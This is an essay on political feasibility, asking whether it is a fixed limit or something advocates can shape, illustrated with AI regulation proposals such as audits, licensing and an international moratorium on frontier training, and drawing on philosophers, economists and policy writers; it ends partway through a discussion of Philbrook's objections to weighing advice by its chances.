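# Whether political feasibility is a fixed constraint or something advocates shape

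## What it means to call a policy politically feasible

A policy is politically feasible if some person or body could bring it about by trying, and it is more feasible the more likely they would be to succeed. In AI policy, many people who want governments to regulate the technology believe the danger calls for more than a legislature would pass today. Such an advocate can propose the needed measure, which is the policy she believes the problem requires, or a passable measure, which is a weaker policy she thinks could become law now. The choice depends largely on what kind of limit she means when she says the needed measure "cannot pass". If the limit is fixed, like a law of physics, proposing the measure wastes effort. If it consists of what a few hundred legislators currently want, the proposal or the campaign around it might change what they want.

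AI policy proposals vary widely in strictness. The mildest would require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to publish a safety plan and follow it. Somewhat stricter proposals would require them to report serious incidents and admit outside auditors. Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model. A moratorium would temporarily stop the training of models above some size, in one country or by agreement among several. The strictest proposal is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, either permanently or until developers can meet some condition of safety and public consent. The strictest policy is not necessarily the one that is needed. Someone who thinks the main risk is careless release may believe that audits are needed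 and could pass, in which case she doesn't have to choose between a necessary policy and a feasible one.

An international moratorium on frontier AI training is a useful test case because people often dismiss it as impossible and its obstacles are very different in kind. Suppose the proposal is that all governments with large AI industries agree to forbid any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a fixed amount of computing power.

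### Two tests

Much of the recent philosophical debate starts from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012). The paper begins with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and turns that idea into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*.

A proposal either passes or fails the first test. An agent can feasibly bring about an outcome in given circumstances only by an action that violates no hard constraint, which is a limit that no action can remove, such as a law of logic or nature. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a theory that requires every citizen to receive more than the average national income. No government could carry that out, because it is mathematically impossible.

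The second test is scalar, meaning that it treats feasibility as a matter of degree. One outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable given the soft constraints, assuming the relevant agent tries to bring it about. Soft constraints are economic, institutional, cultural or motivational obstacles that make success less likely but that people can change. Lawford-Smith's example is socialist reform in a capitalist economy. Such reform is possible, but entrenched institutions and the number of people who support them make it unlikely to succeed.

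Lawford-Smith puts both ideas into symbols. Let O be an outcome, A an action open to some agent, and P(O | A) the probability of the outcome given the action. Then:

- O is feasible in the binary sense if and only if there is some A for which P(O | A) > 0.
- The scalar feasibility of O equals P(O | max A), where max A is the best action available for producing O.

The word "best" matters. We should judge how feasible it is to break a window by the chance that it breaks when someone throws a brick at it, not when someone stares at it. Likewise, the failure of a feeble campaign for a moratorium would be weak evidence of how feasible a moratorium is.

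The probability that matters is the chance of success if someone tries, which can differ from the chance that the thing will happen. *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the field, gives the example of Australia invading Tuvalu, which it almost certainly won't do but plainly could. The effort something takes is also separate from its chance of success. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, though it would take all his time and money. The performance would be very hard but still feasible. Putting all one's money on black at a casino is easy, but the chance of doubling it that way is slightly under a half.

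People sometimes call a policy infeasible when they mean that it would cost too much, and some philosophers have defended that usage. Southwood rejects it because one can always grant that a policy would be extremely costly and still ask whether it is feasible. He also cites unpublished work with Matthew Lindauer in which people's reluctance to call a costly option feasible could disappear once the experimenters spelled out the costs. An economist who says that a moratorium on frontier training is "not feasible" because countries would forgo growth has given a reason not to want one, but has not addressed whether governments could agree to one.

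A moratorium passes the binary test because nothing in logic or physics prevents governments from forbidding large computations. Lawford-Smith would expect this, because serious political proposals hardly ever break a permanent hard constraint that binds everyone, and she concludes that the binary test is of little use in politics. The scalar test is more useful. On her view, feasibility is one consideration to weigh alongside how good the outcome would be and what the attempt would risk, so an unlikely outcome can be worth pursuing if it is good enough.

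Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, describes strikers deciding whether to demand a 10% raise, which they would very probably get, or a 20% raise, which they probably would not. If they are in severe poverty, the odds favour asking for 10%. If they could cope with losing, demanding 20% is easier to defend. Gilabert also warns against setting a fixed probability below which an option counts as infeasible, because doing so discards comparisons that people need, such as between two options that are both above the cut-off. An AI advocate who sorts proposals into "possible" and "impossible" loses the same kind of information. Licensing and a ban on superintelligence may both be labelled impossible, although one may be many times more probable than the other.

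### Feasible for whom

Both tests require specifying an agent, and the answer can change completely with the agent. In Lawford-Smith's example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on emigration, but hardly feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would have to lift the restrictions first. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, a defence and revision of the 2012 account, makes a similar point about American health care. A senator can make a reform bill more likely to pass by voting for it, but a small group of volunteers with ordinary jobs has to change the minds of voters and politicians, which takes far more time and money than they have. The senator may well lose her seat for the vote, but Silva holds that this makes the vote riskier for her, not less feasible.

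The rule behind these examples is that other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint, because it is part of the setting in which an agent acts, but the agent's own motivation does not. Lawford-Smith's reason is moral, and David Estlund has developed it in his work on unwillingness and inability. If not wanting to do something made it infeasible, anyone could escape a duty by not wanting to perform it.

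A policy's feasibility can differ greatly between actors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the president of the country with the largest AI industry would have a 5% chance of concluding a moratorium this year if she did her best. A small charity's best campaign would leave a 2% chance that she tries, and there is no other route to a moratorium. The feasibility of a moratorium this year is then 5% for the president and 0.1% for the charity (0.02 × 0.05). The charity's figure is lower only because it accounts for the president's unwillingness to try, whereas hers assumes that she does her best.

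Lawford-Smith makes an exception to this rule for severe pathologies, which count against feasibility because a person who has one would fail even if she tried. Gilabert goes further. He describes a worker who finds it hard to join a strike because she tends to let others carry the burden. He says she is still able to join, but the tendency affects how feasible joining is for her. If that is right, a legislator's habit of giving way to her party leaders might slightly lower the feasibility of her own vote, and the line between "won't" and "can't" is less sharp than Lawford-Smith wants it to be. This makes little difference to advocates, because from the outside a legislator's reluctance is a soft constraint on either view.

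International agreements raise a harder problem because no single agent can make one. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has a procedure for making joint decisions and coordinating its members, so a fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard but unorganized individuals, most of them unwilling, cannot. She considers global carbon neutrality possible because countries could achieve it if each took steps within its power. But she does not call it feasible, because that would ignore collective action problems, in which each party would rather leave the effort to the others. The same reasoning seems to apply to a moratorium on AI training.

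Southwood objects that many of the most important questions in politics concern whether a disunited collection of people or states can become united enough to act. Such questions are hard even to state on an account that presupposes an agent, as the 2012 account does. He also notes that a group may be unable to work together even if each member can do its part. The criticism seems fair, and it means that "is a moratorium feasible for the world?" has no clear answer on the 2012 account. One can still ask how probable an agreement is if a particular government makes the best offer it can. That question specifies an agent and is closer to what a foreign ministry would need to know.

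### Feasible by when

Philosophers distinguish synchronic feasibility, which is feasibility at a given moment, from diachronic feasibility, which is feasibility over time, where certain steps have to come first. Lawford-Smith, for example, cannot speak Portuguese now, but she can enrol in a class, so it is in her power to speak it later. Silva gives the political example of same-sex marriage in the United States, which had poor prospects in the 1980s but good ones by the 2010s.

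The Portuguese case also shows that some limits fall between hard and soft because they can be loosened only after earlier steps. Lawford-Smith observes that the absolute limit of a budget or a workforce is a hard constraint on a building project today, though it may not be one next year. Training more workers, for example, takes time. A lack of knowledge can be a similar limit. Hamlin gives the example of space flight, which the laws of nature always allowed but which nobody in the early twentieth century knew how to achieve. He adds that wanting something currently out of reach, such as the eradication of a disease that has no vaccine, can be a good reason to fund the research that would make it possible.

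Sorted this way, the main obstacles to an international moratorium look roughly as follows.

| Obstacle | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained before the agreement already exist | Hard | Nothing: an agreement can only stop later training runs |
| Some governments want a total halt that exempts their own laboratories | Hard | Nothing, as long as they insist on both: the terms contradict each other |
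| Ministers and legislators oppose a halt | Soft now | Persuasion, bargaining, elections |
| AI companies and their investors would lose money and lobby against it | Soft now | Compensation, opposing lobbies, disagreement among the companies |
| Ratifying a treaty in the United States takes two thirds of the senators voting | Soft now | More votes, or an agreement in another legal form |
| No international inspectorate has staff trained to check data centres for forbidden training runs | Soft only after earlier steps | Funding, recruitment and training, probably over years |
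| Governments lack a proven way to confirm a halt without exposing commercial and military secrets | Soft only after earlier steps | Research and trials |
| The governments concerned have no standing body through which to decide such matters together | Soft only after earlier steps | Smaller agreements that create one |

The hard rows exclude only terms that cancel each other out and a moratorium that would return the world to an earlier state of the technology. Everything else people usually mention belongs in the other two groups.

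Some constraints are difficult to classify as hard or soft, particularly distrust between rival governments. A government's fear that its rival will go on training in secret is a matter of motivation, so it counts as a soft constraint now. But persuasion will hardly remove that fear while nobody can inspect the rival's data centres, so in practice much of the distrust can ease only after the work on inspection. A pessimist might answer that great powers will never accept inspection of something so valuable, whatever method engineers develop. That forecast is serious and may be correct, but it is still about motivation. To establish a hard constraint, the pessimist would have to show that no sequence of steps could change the motivation, which nobody can show from governments' current attitudes.

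A longer time horizon changes the probabilities as well as the categories. Suppose the charity gives up on getting a moratorium this year and funds research on inspection over ten years instead. Suppose also that this research has a 40% chance of producing a workable method, and that governments would have a 10% chance of agreeing to a moratorium with such a method and a 1% chance without one. The chance of a moratorium within the decade is then 4.6% (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01), compared with 0.1% for this year. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that an organisation's chance of achieving the same policy can vary greatly with the deadline.

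Lawford-Smith's scalar test gives the probability of an outcome given an action, but an advocate deciding how to spend a budget also needs to know how much the action raises that probability. In the charity example, if there was a 30% chance that other people would have produced the method anyway, the chance of a moratorium without the charity's money was already 3.7%, and the charity added less than one percentage point.

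Silva concedes that nobody can assess whether a state of affairs will be feasible in 500 years, but he thinks estimates a few decades ahead are manageable, partly because legislators can bind future policy. One way is to pass a "sunrise" law, which takes effect many years later, when the people who would have resisted an immediate change have less reason to. His example is a ban on meat advertising, written into the American constitution with a fifty-year delay. A moratorium with a distant start date might attract votes in the same way, although frontier AI has been changing so fast that a long delay could defeat the purpose.

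### Whether scarcity makes soft limits hard

The political philosopher David Wiens thinks the division into hard and soft constraints is misleading. *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (Wiens, 2014) borrows a tool from economics, the production possibility frontier, which separates the combinations of goods an economy can produce, given its inputs and techniques, from those it cannot. Wiens extends it to politics by treating institutional capacity, technology, money and motivation as resources. People can convert one resource into another, as when a state uses its schools to cultivate civic habits, and they can invest now to have more later. But conversion has limits, and people cannot use the same resources for two purposes at once. On this account, an outcome is feasible only if people can actually reach some stock of resources that would suffice to produce it. Hard limits therefore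 lie behind the soft ones, even if nobody can say exactly where they are.

Wiens's most telling point is that a society might be able to meet each of a goal's requirements separately but not all of them together, because it would have to use up one resource to obtain another. His example is a goal that takes 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A moratorium could easily have this structure. A government might be able to win over its own legislature if it made that its sole priority, or to pay for an inspectorate, or to gain a rival's confidence through years of concessions, but the concessions might then turn the legislature against it.

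Silva has three replies. First, he says that any absolute limit on resources was a hard constraint from the beginning and doesn't make the remaining constraints less soft. The United States has the means to run a fairer and more efficient health system, as other countries' systems show. Political culture and vested interests stand in the way, and persuasion or trade-offs could get around those. Second, he objects to adding up the whole world's resources, because feasibility depends on what each agent has at its disposal, and a limit that stops the volunteers may not stop the senator. Third, he argues that Wiens brings in competing goals too early. Someone can find out whether they can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without first checking whether they could also make every other dish they like. Silva would assess one outcome at a time and consider the competition between goals afterwards,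 when deciding what to do all things considered.

The first two replies preserve the distinction. The third answers only part of the objection, because the goal with four requirements is a single cake. The scalar test handles this case better than either writer acknowledges. The probability of a moratorium given a government's best action is the probability of meeting all its requirements together, so any conflict among them already lowers it. Wiens's argument does undermine the habit of judging obstacles one at a time. An advocate who lists the obstacles, finds that each could be overcome, and concludes that the policy is within reach has not asked whether someone with finite money and staff could overcome them all together.

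Wiens also argues that calling something infeasible now but possibly feasible later just means that it is feasible now by a long and complicated route. Silva answers that some changes depend on younger generations replacing older ones, and that it would be odd to call same-sex marriage highly feasible in the 1980s on that basis. The disagreement shrinks once the claim includes a date. "A moratorium this year" and "a moratorium within ten years" are different outcomes with different probabilities, and both writers could accept an estimate for each.

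### What people use feasibility claims for

Part of the confusion arises because people use the word "feasible" for several purposes. Carey (2025) argues in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that philosophers are wrong to look for a single purpose of feasibility claims, since people use them for at least four.

The binary test suits a speaker who wants to rule an option out of discussion, although Carey accepts that people may also reasonably set aside something merely far-fetched, such as a plan to fund a campaign by winning the lottery. A speaker who is deciding where to put effort needs to predict the actual chance of success, which must account for the chance that the people whose help is needed will never try. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and have good reason to think that an appeal to human dignity will move too few voters and that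 an appeal to the cost of executions would do better. He says it would be irresponsible of them to ignore this, even though the voters are capable of responding to the argument from dignity.

A third use is comparison. To call a proposal feasible may mean that it sufficiently resembles something that has already worked elsewhere, as when a supporter of a moratorium points out that governments have agreed to limit nuclear tests. The strength of such a claim depends on how close the resemblance is. The fourth use is to assign blame. If a disaster followed the defeat of a moratorium, people would ask whether the legislators could have passed it, and "we did not want to" would not excuse them. People assigning blame therefore set aside the legislators' unwillingness, which they would have to consider when predicting whether a moratorium would pass.

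So a campaigner and a minister can disagree about whether a moratorium is feasible while agreeing on the facts. The campaigner who calls it feasible may mean that ministers could agree to one if they chose and are responsible for that choice, while the minister who calls it infeasible may mean that they will not choose to. Carey regards both claims as legitimate if the speakers make clear which one they are making. He also warns that overly gloomy forecasts can steer people towards worse outcomes than they could have had, and that those outcomes may then make the better ones harder to reach.

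### What "it cannot pass" usually reports

Officials seldom describe feasibility in terms of probability. Wiens quotes Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, who said 2017 was "not feasible" as a starting date for a continental free trade regime in Africa, and Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases at that stage. Wiens takes these remarks to show that ordinary speakers apply the yes-or-no notion of feasibility to economic and institutional limits, which is surely right as a description of how people talk. But both men were speaking about a particular time, and neither said the policy could never happen. African governments signed a continental free trade agreement in 2018.

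A congressional aide who tells a charity that a moratorium on AI training "cannot pass" usually doesn't mean that the idea is contradictory. She means roughly that, with the present members and their present views, even the charity's best possible campaign would have very little chance of getting a moratorium through before the session ends. She may well be right, and a charity with one year's money should take her seriously. But her estimate applies only to what this charity can do this session, not to what the leaders of the majority party could do in the same session or what the charity could do in ten years. It is also less certain than it sounds, at least about anything distant, since Wiens doubts that anyone can locate the feasibility frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. When a legislator whose colleagues have the votes says "we cannot pass this", she may simply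 mean that they do not intend to.

Advocates often express the same idea in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank. The window covers only some of the factors that affect feasibility. A policy well inside it can fail because a committee chair blocks it or because it lacks funding, and in an emergency a government may adopt something that no politician would have defended a month earlier. The concept also does not explain why the window moves. If a moratorium was outside the window one year and inside it two years later, opinion about what a politician can respectably say has changed, but we need other evidence to tell whether a campaign, an accident or an election changed it.

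## The case for proposing what can pass now

Many people who work on legislation for a living think advocates should ask for the best measure the current legislature would accept. Economists teach their students to optimize subject to constraints, and in *Will the twain ever meet?* the economist Alan Blinder (2024) tells them to treat political constraints the same way. He says virtually all economists would fight climate change with a carbon tax. But a carbon tax had negligible support in Congress, so President Biden pushed through the Inflation Reduction Act, which relies on subsidies and tax incentives for clean technology. Blinder considers the act inefficient but thinks the world is almost certainly better off with it.

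### Feasibility as part of the analyst's job

In 1962 the economist James Buchanan complained that his colleagues worked out what an efficient government would do but neglected what might go wrong when real politicians tried to do it. He said economists admired one another for avoiding questions of political feasibility, and he called the refusal to examine them "incomplete scholarship". In 2020 a former colleague of his, who writes as DBx on the blog Cafe Hayek, quoted the passage and thought the profession had hardly improved. But Buchanan was asking economists to study politics, and someone can do that carefully and still decide to propose a measure that will lose.

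Arnold Meltsner's *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis* (1972) gave analysts a procedure for assessing political feasibility. The analyst lists the people and groups who might support, oppose or ignore a proposal. She works out what each wants and believes, and what resources each can use (money, information, position, skill). She also identifies where the decision will be made, such as in a subcommittee or a meeting of department heads. Then she estimates how much support exists and what bargains could add to it.

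In *On the notion of political feasibility* (1975), Giandomenico Majone thought that analysts used the term too loosely, and that an analyst who calls a policy politically infeasible should be prepared to name the constraint that stops it. He grouped the constraints into three kinds: a shortage of political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its costs and benefits, and the rules of the institutions that have to act. He also complained that people confuse feasibility with political cost.

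Suppose a congressional aide tells a campaigner that a licensing system for AI developers is infeasible. She may mean that the sponsor does not have enough votes, that the bill puts its whole cost on companies in a few powerful members' states, or that the committee in charge will not schedule a hearing. The campaigner could address the cost problem by changing who pays, but that would not get the bill a hearing.

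Early writers on this subject thought political limits could change. In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, Yehezkel Dror (1969) defined feasibility partly as a probability attached to each policy and partly as a range of options that depends on time. He recommended estimating it with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes forecasts over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between.

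### What a failed bill costs

Legislatures have little time for major changes. Blinder estimates that a new American president rarely has more than 18 months to make policy before attention turns to the midterm elections, in which the president's party usually loses seats. Congress can also handle only a limited number of issues at once, so one bill can displace an unrelated one. An advocacy group with a few staff can handle even fewer, and if they spend the year on a moratorium, nobody is free to draft an audit rule.

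A bill that fails protects no one. If a legislature would have required outside audits this year, and an audit would have caught a dangerous fault in a model, an advocate who held out for licensing and lost gave up a chance to catch that fault.

As a member of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, Blinder saw an ambitious proposal fail. Clinton's first budget included a broad tax on energy, known as the BTU tax. Members of Congress objected that it was unfair to farmers, coal miners and aluminium plants, and they won so many exemptions that the administration replaced it with a small rise in the gasoline tax, which barely passed. Blinder contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the banking crisis. Its negotiators left most of the country's overlapping regulators in place, rightly in Blinder's view, because powerful members of Congress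 would have defended the agencies they oversaw, and that fight could have defeated the whole bill.

The BTU tax is weak evidence for his advice because the administration asked for a large tax and got a small one, and nobody knows whether asking for the small one first would have got it more or less. The Dodd-Frank example is better evidence because the negotiators had a valuable bill to lose.

Passing a law does not guarantee that it will last. The Inflation Reduction Act passed on a party-line vote, and in 2025 a Congress controlled by the other party ended many of its clean-energy tax credits early. An advocate comparing a measure that can pass now with one that is needed should therefore ask how long the first would last after a change of government.

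### Posner and Weisbach on climate treaties

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach give the fullest argument for taking other people's interests as they are. They favour both a climate treaty and a fairer distribution of wealth, but they argue that the best way to get an effective treaty, and possibly the only way, is to leave redistribution and historical wrongs out of it. The treaty would have to require every country to reduce its emissions and leave each one better off in its own view.

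They call this condition International Paretianism, after the economic term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that helps someone and harms nobody. Critics took it for a moral principle and objected that it favours rich countries. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, reply that it is a limit on what is feasible. A state's interest here is whatever the state perceives it to be, including any moral aims it actually has.

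They compare the condition to what economists call a participation constraint. If a government taxed people on the income they reported and never checked, people would have a reason to hide income. A workable tax has to leave people at least as well off if they comply as if they cheat, and the economist looks for the best tax that meets this condition. Likewise, the best treaty has to be chosen from those that governments have reason to sign.

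The evidence for the condition is historical. Most treaties deal with routine matters such as extradition, embassies and fisheries, where each side gains something. The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest parallel to a climate treaty, and the United States approached Europe about it only after concluding that it would benefit from cutting those chemicals even if no other country did. Human rights treaties are only an apparent exception, because liberal democracies mostly did not have to change their practices to comply, and where they did, they issued reservations that excused them. Posner and Weisbach conclude that anyone who proposes a treaty against some states' interests has to explain why governments would now behave so differently.

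That is a fair demand, but the record of past treaties is weaker evidence of what governments would accept under pressure that nobody has yet applied. Posner and Weisbach also believe that climate negotiations failed partly because of attention to appealing but infeasible proposals, but they offer little support for this. Governments that did not want to pay for emissions cuts might have rejected a modest treaty too.

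The main objection is that their condition rewards unwilling countries. A country with little to fear from climate change gains little from a treaty, so other countries may have to pay it to join. Posner and Weisbach accept that very poor and vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh might have to pay rich ones such as the United States. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, in *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, a review of their book, calls that image "dreadful". John Broome, a philosopher who defends a related scheme financed by borrowing from richer future generations, admits that under such arrangements the victims of emissions in effect bribe the emitters. Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, adds the practical difficulty that a large country that knows the treaty depends on it has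 a reason to turn down a sufficient payment and hold out for a bigger one.

Posner and Weisbach answer that governments will not sign the fairer treaties one can imagine, and that their own, though less fair, would still leave the world better off than no treaty. In a passage from their book quoted in Bernstein's *No Justice in Climate Policy?* (2016), they say it would be "a cruel irony" if arguments about justice prevented an agreement, because poor nations would suffer most from the failure. One of the two made the same point in a 2012 exchange on the international law blog Opinio Juris (*LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2*), writing that countries that benefit little from a treaty will not accept large burdens under it. Posner and Weisbach also suggest that leaders may have some freedom to be generous when bargaining over who gets what, because voters might punish a leader for a treaty that leaves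 them worse off than before but not for one that gains them less than it could have. They admit that they don't know whether this is so.

If the only choices are an unfair treaty and no treaty, their answer is good. Budolfson argues that there are other choices, because a country's interests depend on what other countries do. He describes a treaty whose members tax their own emissions and may put tariffs on countries that don't. A country that would otherwise gain nothing by joining might then join to avoid the tariffs, and nobody would have to pay it to join.

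Posner and Weisbach's own evidence supports him. They count the human rights treaties as consistent with their condition even though, by their account, authoritarian governments signed some of them in response to threats. Those governments were better off signing than refusing, but not better off than if nobody had threatened them. If threats are allowed, the condition requires only that each government prefer signing to refusing, and other governments can do a lot to make refusing unpleasant.

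Applied strictly, the condition might even rule out the treaty its defenders want. Budolfson cites a well-known economic model by William Nordhaus in which the best global carbon tax lowers economic output in every region until nearly 2100. If the model is right, transferring money between countries today could not leave all of them better off in the near term. Only something like Broome's proposal to borrow from the future could do that.

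An international moratorium on AI training would raise the same problems. The country with the leading AI companies would give up the most, so by Posner and Weisbach's reasoning the others might have to compensate it. Before talks began, every government would also have a reason to look determined to keep training models, because the more reluctant it seemed to stop, the more it could ask for.

### The ratchet argument in AI policy

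Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that people in his field think too much about the Overton window. The concept allows for a radical proposal to backfire and leave politicians with fewer respectable options, but Levin thinks the metaphor makes this hard to see, since people who try to open a window seldom close it by accident. He presented this as his opinion and said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side. He also allowed that a healthy movement might include both people who make radical proposals and people who propose what can pass now.

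One alternative he recommends is the ratchet. A small law can act as one if it is hard to repeal and leaves less to ask for next time. The more effective groups in Washington seem to Levin to look for small gains that are worth having in themselves and that bring their ideal policy closer. In the discussion that followed, a defender of this view cited the farm lobby, which stays on good terms with everybody and keeps winning more than ten billion dollars a year in subsidies.

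The same defender pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. Officials would gain experience with the information, and a later government would only have to expand an office and legal powers that already existed. People would also get used to the idea that the government should have this information.

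President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The federal AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up around the same time, survived with a new name and a changed mission. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, so the episode is a stronger argument against relying on executive orders than against taking small steps. Still, advocates cannot assume that a first step will last just because it was modest.

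A Washington veteran raised a different doubt about Levin's argument. Congress now passes fewer bills, and those it passes tend to be either very large or "must-pass" packages that carry many small provisions. If so, a modest standalone bill may have little advantage over an ambitious one, and the advocate of a small measure needs a package to attach it to. Some of the provisions added to these packages are controversial. Blinder describes how the negotiators of the 2023 agreement on the national debt added approval for a gas pipeline at the last minute, despite years of opposition from environmentalists, because they needed Senator Joe Manchin's vote.

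Building on small gains also takes time. Levin's defender argued that even an advocate who expects the danger to arrive in only five years would do better to win a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026 than to ask for everything at once. But he accepted that, if there is no time to build on the first gains, it is better to take a 2% chance on the policy that would work. An advocate's choice of tactics therefore depends partly on her forecast of AI progress, and partly on whether a small law makes people want more or persuades them that the problem is solved. Researchers have tested how people respond to partial measures in experiments.

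### Credibility and access

Levin's other concern is reputation. Policymakers have too little time to examine every proposal, so they rely on signs of credibility and agreement among experts. A proposal that seems wild to them can therefore damage the person who made it, their allies and the idea itself. Advocates call this "poisoning the well".

An adviser who loses a legislator's trust loses the chance to improve the details of whatever passes. Blinder thinks economists should value working on details more than they do, because politicians and the public pay less attention to details than to headlines, which leaves experts more room to shape them. He warns that economists who talk about efficiency and hardly mention fairness look out of touch and make themselves irrelevant. In AI policy, an audit law might be useless or valuable depending on who chooses the auditor, and the person best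 placed to settle that may be someone the committee's staff already trust.

The example in the discussion of Levin's argument was a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He called for an international halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Levin's defender regularly heard people in policy circles mention "bombing datacenters" as a clearly extreme idea. Some mentioned it in a way that made milder proposals sound reasonable, while others gave it as a reason not to listen to people who worry about AI. These recollections don't show which effect was larger, and experiments on radical demands are better evidence.

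Another participant doubted that radical ideas do much harm in private meetings. He had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside the AI safety community what annoyed them about meetings with advocates, and none had complained that the ideas were too radical. They disliked visitors who were uninformed or rude, or who did not understand which committee had to approve a proposal. The survey was informal, and some policymakers may have been too polite to mention the ideas themselves, but it suggests that advocates can avoid part of the damage by preparing well. Levin's defender replied that ambitious proposals need more preparation, because amending an existing law on export controls is fairly simple, while creating an agency to license training runs is unfamiliar and procedurally complicated.

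Sponsors of a modest bill may still be called extreme. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the largest AI models. Opponents attacked it as a threat to the whole industry, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Companies that oppose any regulation have an incentive to call all of it radical. Before weakening a bill to avoid that label, advocates should find out whether opponents would stop using it.

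Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has argued against building a mass movement for AI safety. One reason to agree with him is that a movement could damage an organisation's credibility. An organisation can decide what its own lobbyists ask for, but it cannot control what thousands of supporters demand in its name, and a legislator may hold it responsible for both. But a legislator can also ignore a well-informed lobbyist if no voters care about the issue. Whether a movement is worth the risk depends on whether AI safety groups mainly lack trust or power, which may differ between legislatures.

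### Fixed limits and slow ones

Most of these arguments can hold even if feasibility is not fixed. The argument that a failed bill protects no one assumes only that the needed measure is unlikely to pass in the current session and that proposing it uses up the chance to pass something else. It would still hold if opinion were certain to change in ten years.

The ratchet argument depends on feasibility changing, since the first law is supposed to make the second easier to pass. People who make this argument agree with their more radical colleagues that advocates can shape what is feasible, but they disagree about whether laws or demands shape it more. The credibility argument also depends on feasibility changing, though mostly for the worse. A careless proposal can make a policy less feasible, and a damaged reputation may take years to repair.

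Posner and Weisbach come closest to treating feasibility as fixed, because they take each state's view of its own interests as given. Even they accept that norms may change, and note that Western nations came to reject the slave trade in the nineteenth century. Their claim is about institutions that people want to create in the immediate future. But they base it on a long record of treaties, and someone convinced by that record will not expect governments' interests to change soon.

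People who recommend measures that can pass now also change what is feasible by how they draft them. Blinder's best example is Social Security, the American pension system, which was running short of money in the early 1980s. In 1983 Congress voted to raise the normal retirement age from 65 to 67, along with other unpopular changes, by 243 to 102 in the House and 58 to 14 in the Senate. The increase did not begin until 2000 and took another 22 years to complete. Blinder attributes the easy passage to this delay, which worked much like the sunrise laws that Silva describes.

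An advocate who expects AI to become dangerous within five years cannot wait seventeen years or rely on a slow ratchet. If she believes feasibility changes slowly, she needs to estimate how slowly, because a limit that takes thirty years to shift is effectively fixed for her.

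## The case for proposing what the problem requires

An adviser who recommends only what seems likely to pass may never say what she thinks should be done. In *'Realism' in Policy Espousal*, Philbrook (1953) accused his fellow economists of doing this. They called a proposal "unrealistic" when it would require many people to change their minds, which often ended the discussion. He remarked that the surest way for an adviser to avoid looking ineffective is to recommend what people would do anyway.

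Philbrook accepted that advisers have to treat some things as fixed. But someone who treated everything as fixed, including what people want, could only make forecasts and would have no reason to advise anybody. Anyone who gives advice assumes it might change somebody's mind. The economists who prided themselves on realism assumed this too, so they and Philbrook disagreed only about which attitudes to try to change and how much the chance of success should affect that choice.

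### When one piece of advice rules out another

In Philbrook's view, the chance of success matters only when an adviser has to choose between two pieces of advice, and she can often give both. Someone who believes a programme should belong to the American states rather than the federal government can say so and still give federal officials good advice on how to run it.

Philbrook considered two reasons why an economist might have to choose, specialization and influence. An economist who spends her career advising the Federal Reserve has no time to study other banking systems, but Philbrook thought she still did not have to choose, because she can avoid implying that the present system is the best one. Influence is a concern because officials listen more readily to criticism from someone who supports their programme, so an economist who says it should not exist may lose the chance to improve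 it. Philbrook agreed that this can happen, but he said that anyone who calls a proposal unrealistic must show that making it would cause that loss in the case at hand.

The warning that an adviser on audit rules would lose credibility by calling for a moratorium is a claim of this kind. By Philbrook's standard, people who make it need evidence that legislators would stop listening to her if they heard her support both measures, and Levin had little such evidence.

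Philbrook dismissed specialization too quickly, though. He was writing mainly about scholars, who can state a view in a few minutes. An advocate can usually say she supports two measures, but a small charity may have the staff to work on only one.

### Six objections to weighing advice by its chances

Philbrook then turned to cases where the adviser really does have to choose. A realist would tell her to consider both how good each result would be and how likely her advice is to bring it about. The standard modern way to combine the two is to calculate expected value. For an action A with possible outcomes O, each with a value V(O):

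EV(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

The adviser chooses the action with the highest total. Philbrook raised six objections to any such method, and some are stronger than others against this version.

Philbrook first complained that nobody can say how much probability should count against a given amount of value. He then imagined a German under Hitler who learns that the regime will probably bayonet a hundred thousand Jews to death. The man could suggest gas as less brutal, which might do some good, or protest against the killing, which would probably achieve nothing. Philbrook thought a method of weighing probability against value was discredited if it might favour suggesting gas.

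The formula solves the problem of scales, because it adds up only value and uses probability as a multiplier. It may also avoid the answer that Philbrook feared, since a protest with one chance in a thousand of stopping the massacre would save a hundred lives on average, while the suggestion about gas would save none. But the formula doesn't account for the view that helping to plan a murder is wrong whatever it achieves. An adviser can rule out such acts before she calculates anything, but then she is relying on her morals rather than the formula. Few people would put help with a weak audit law in the same category, although someone who was sure that AI companies were about to kill everyone might.

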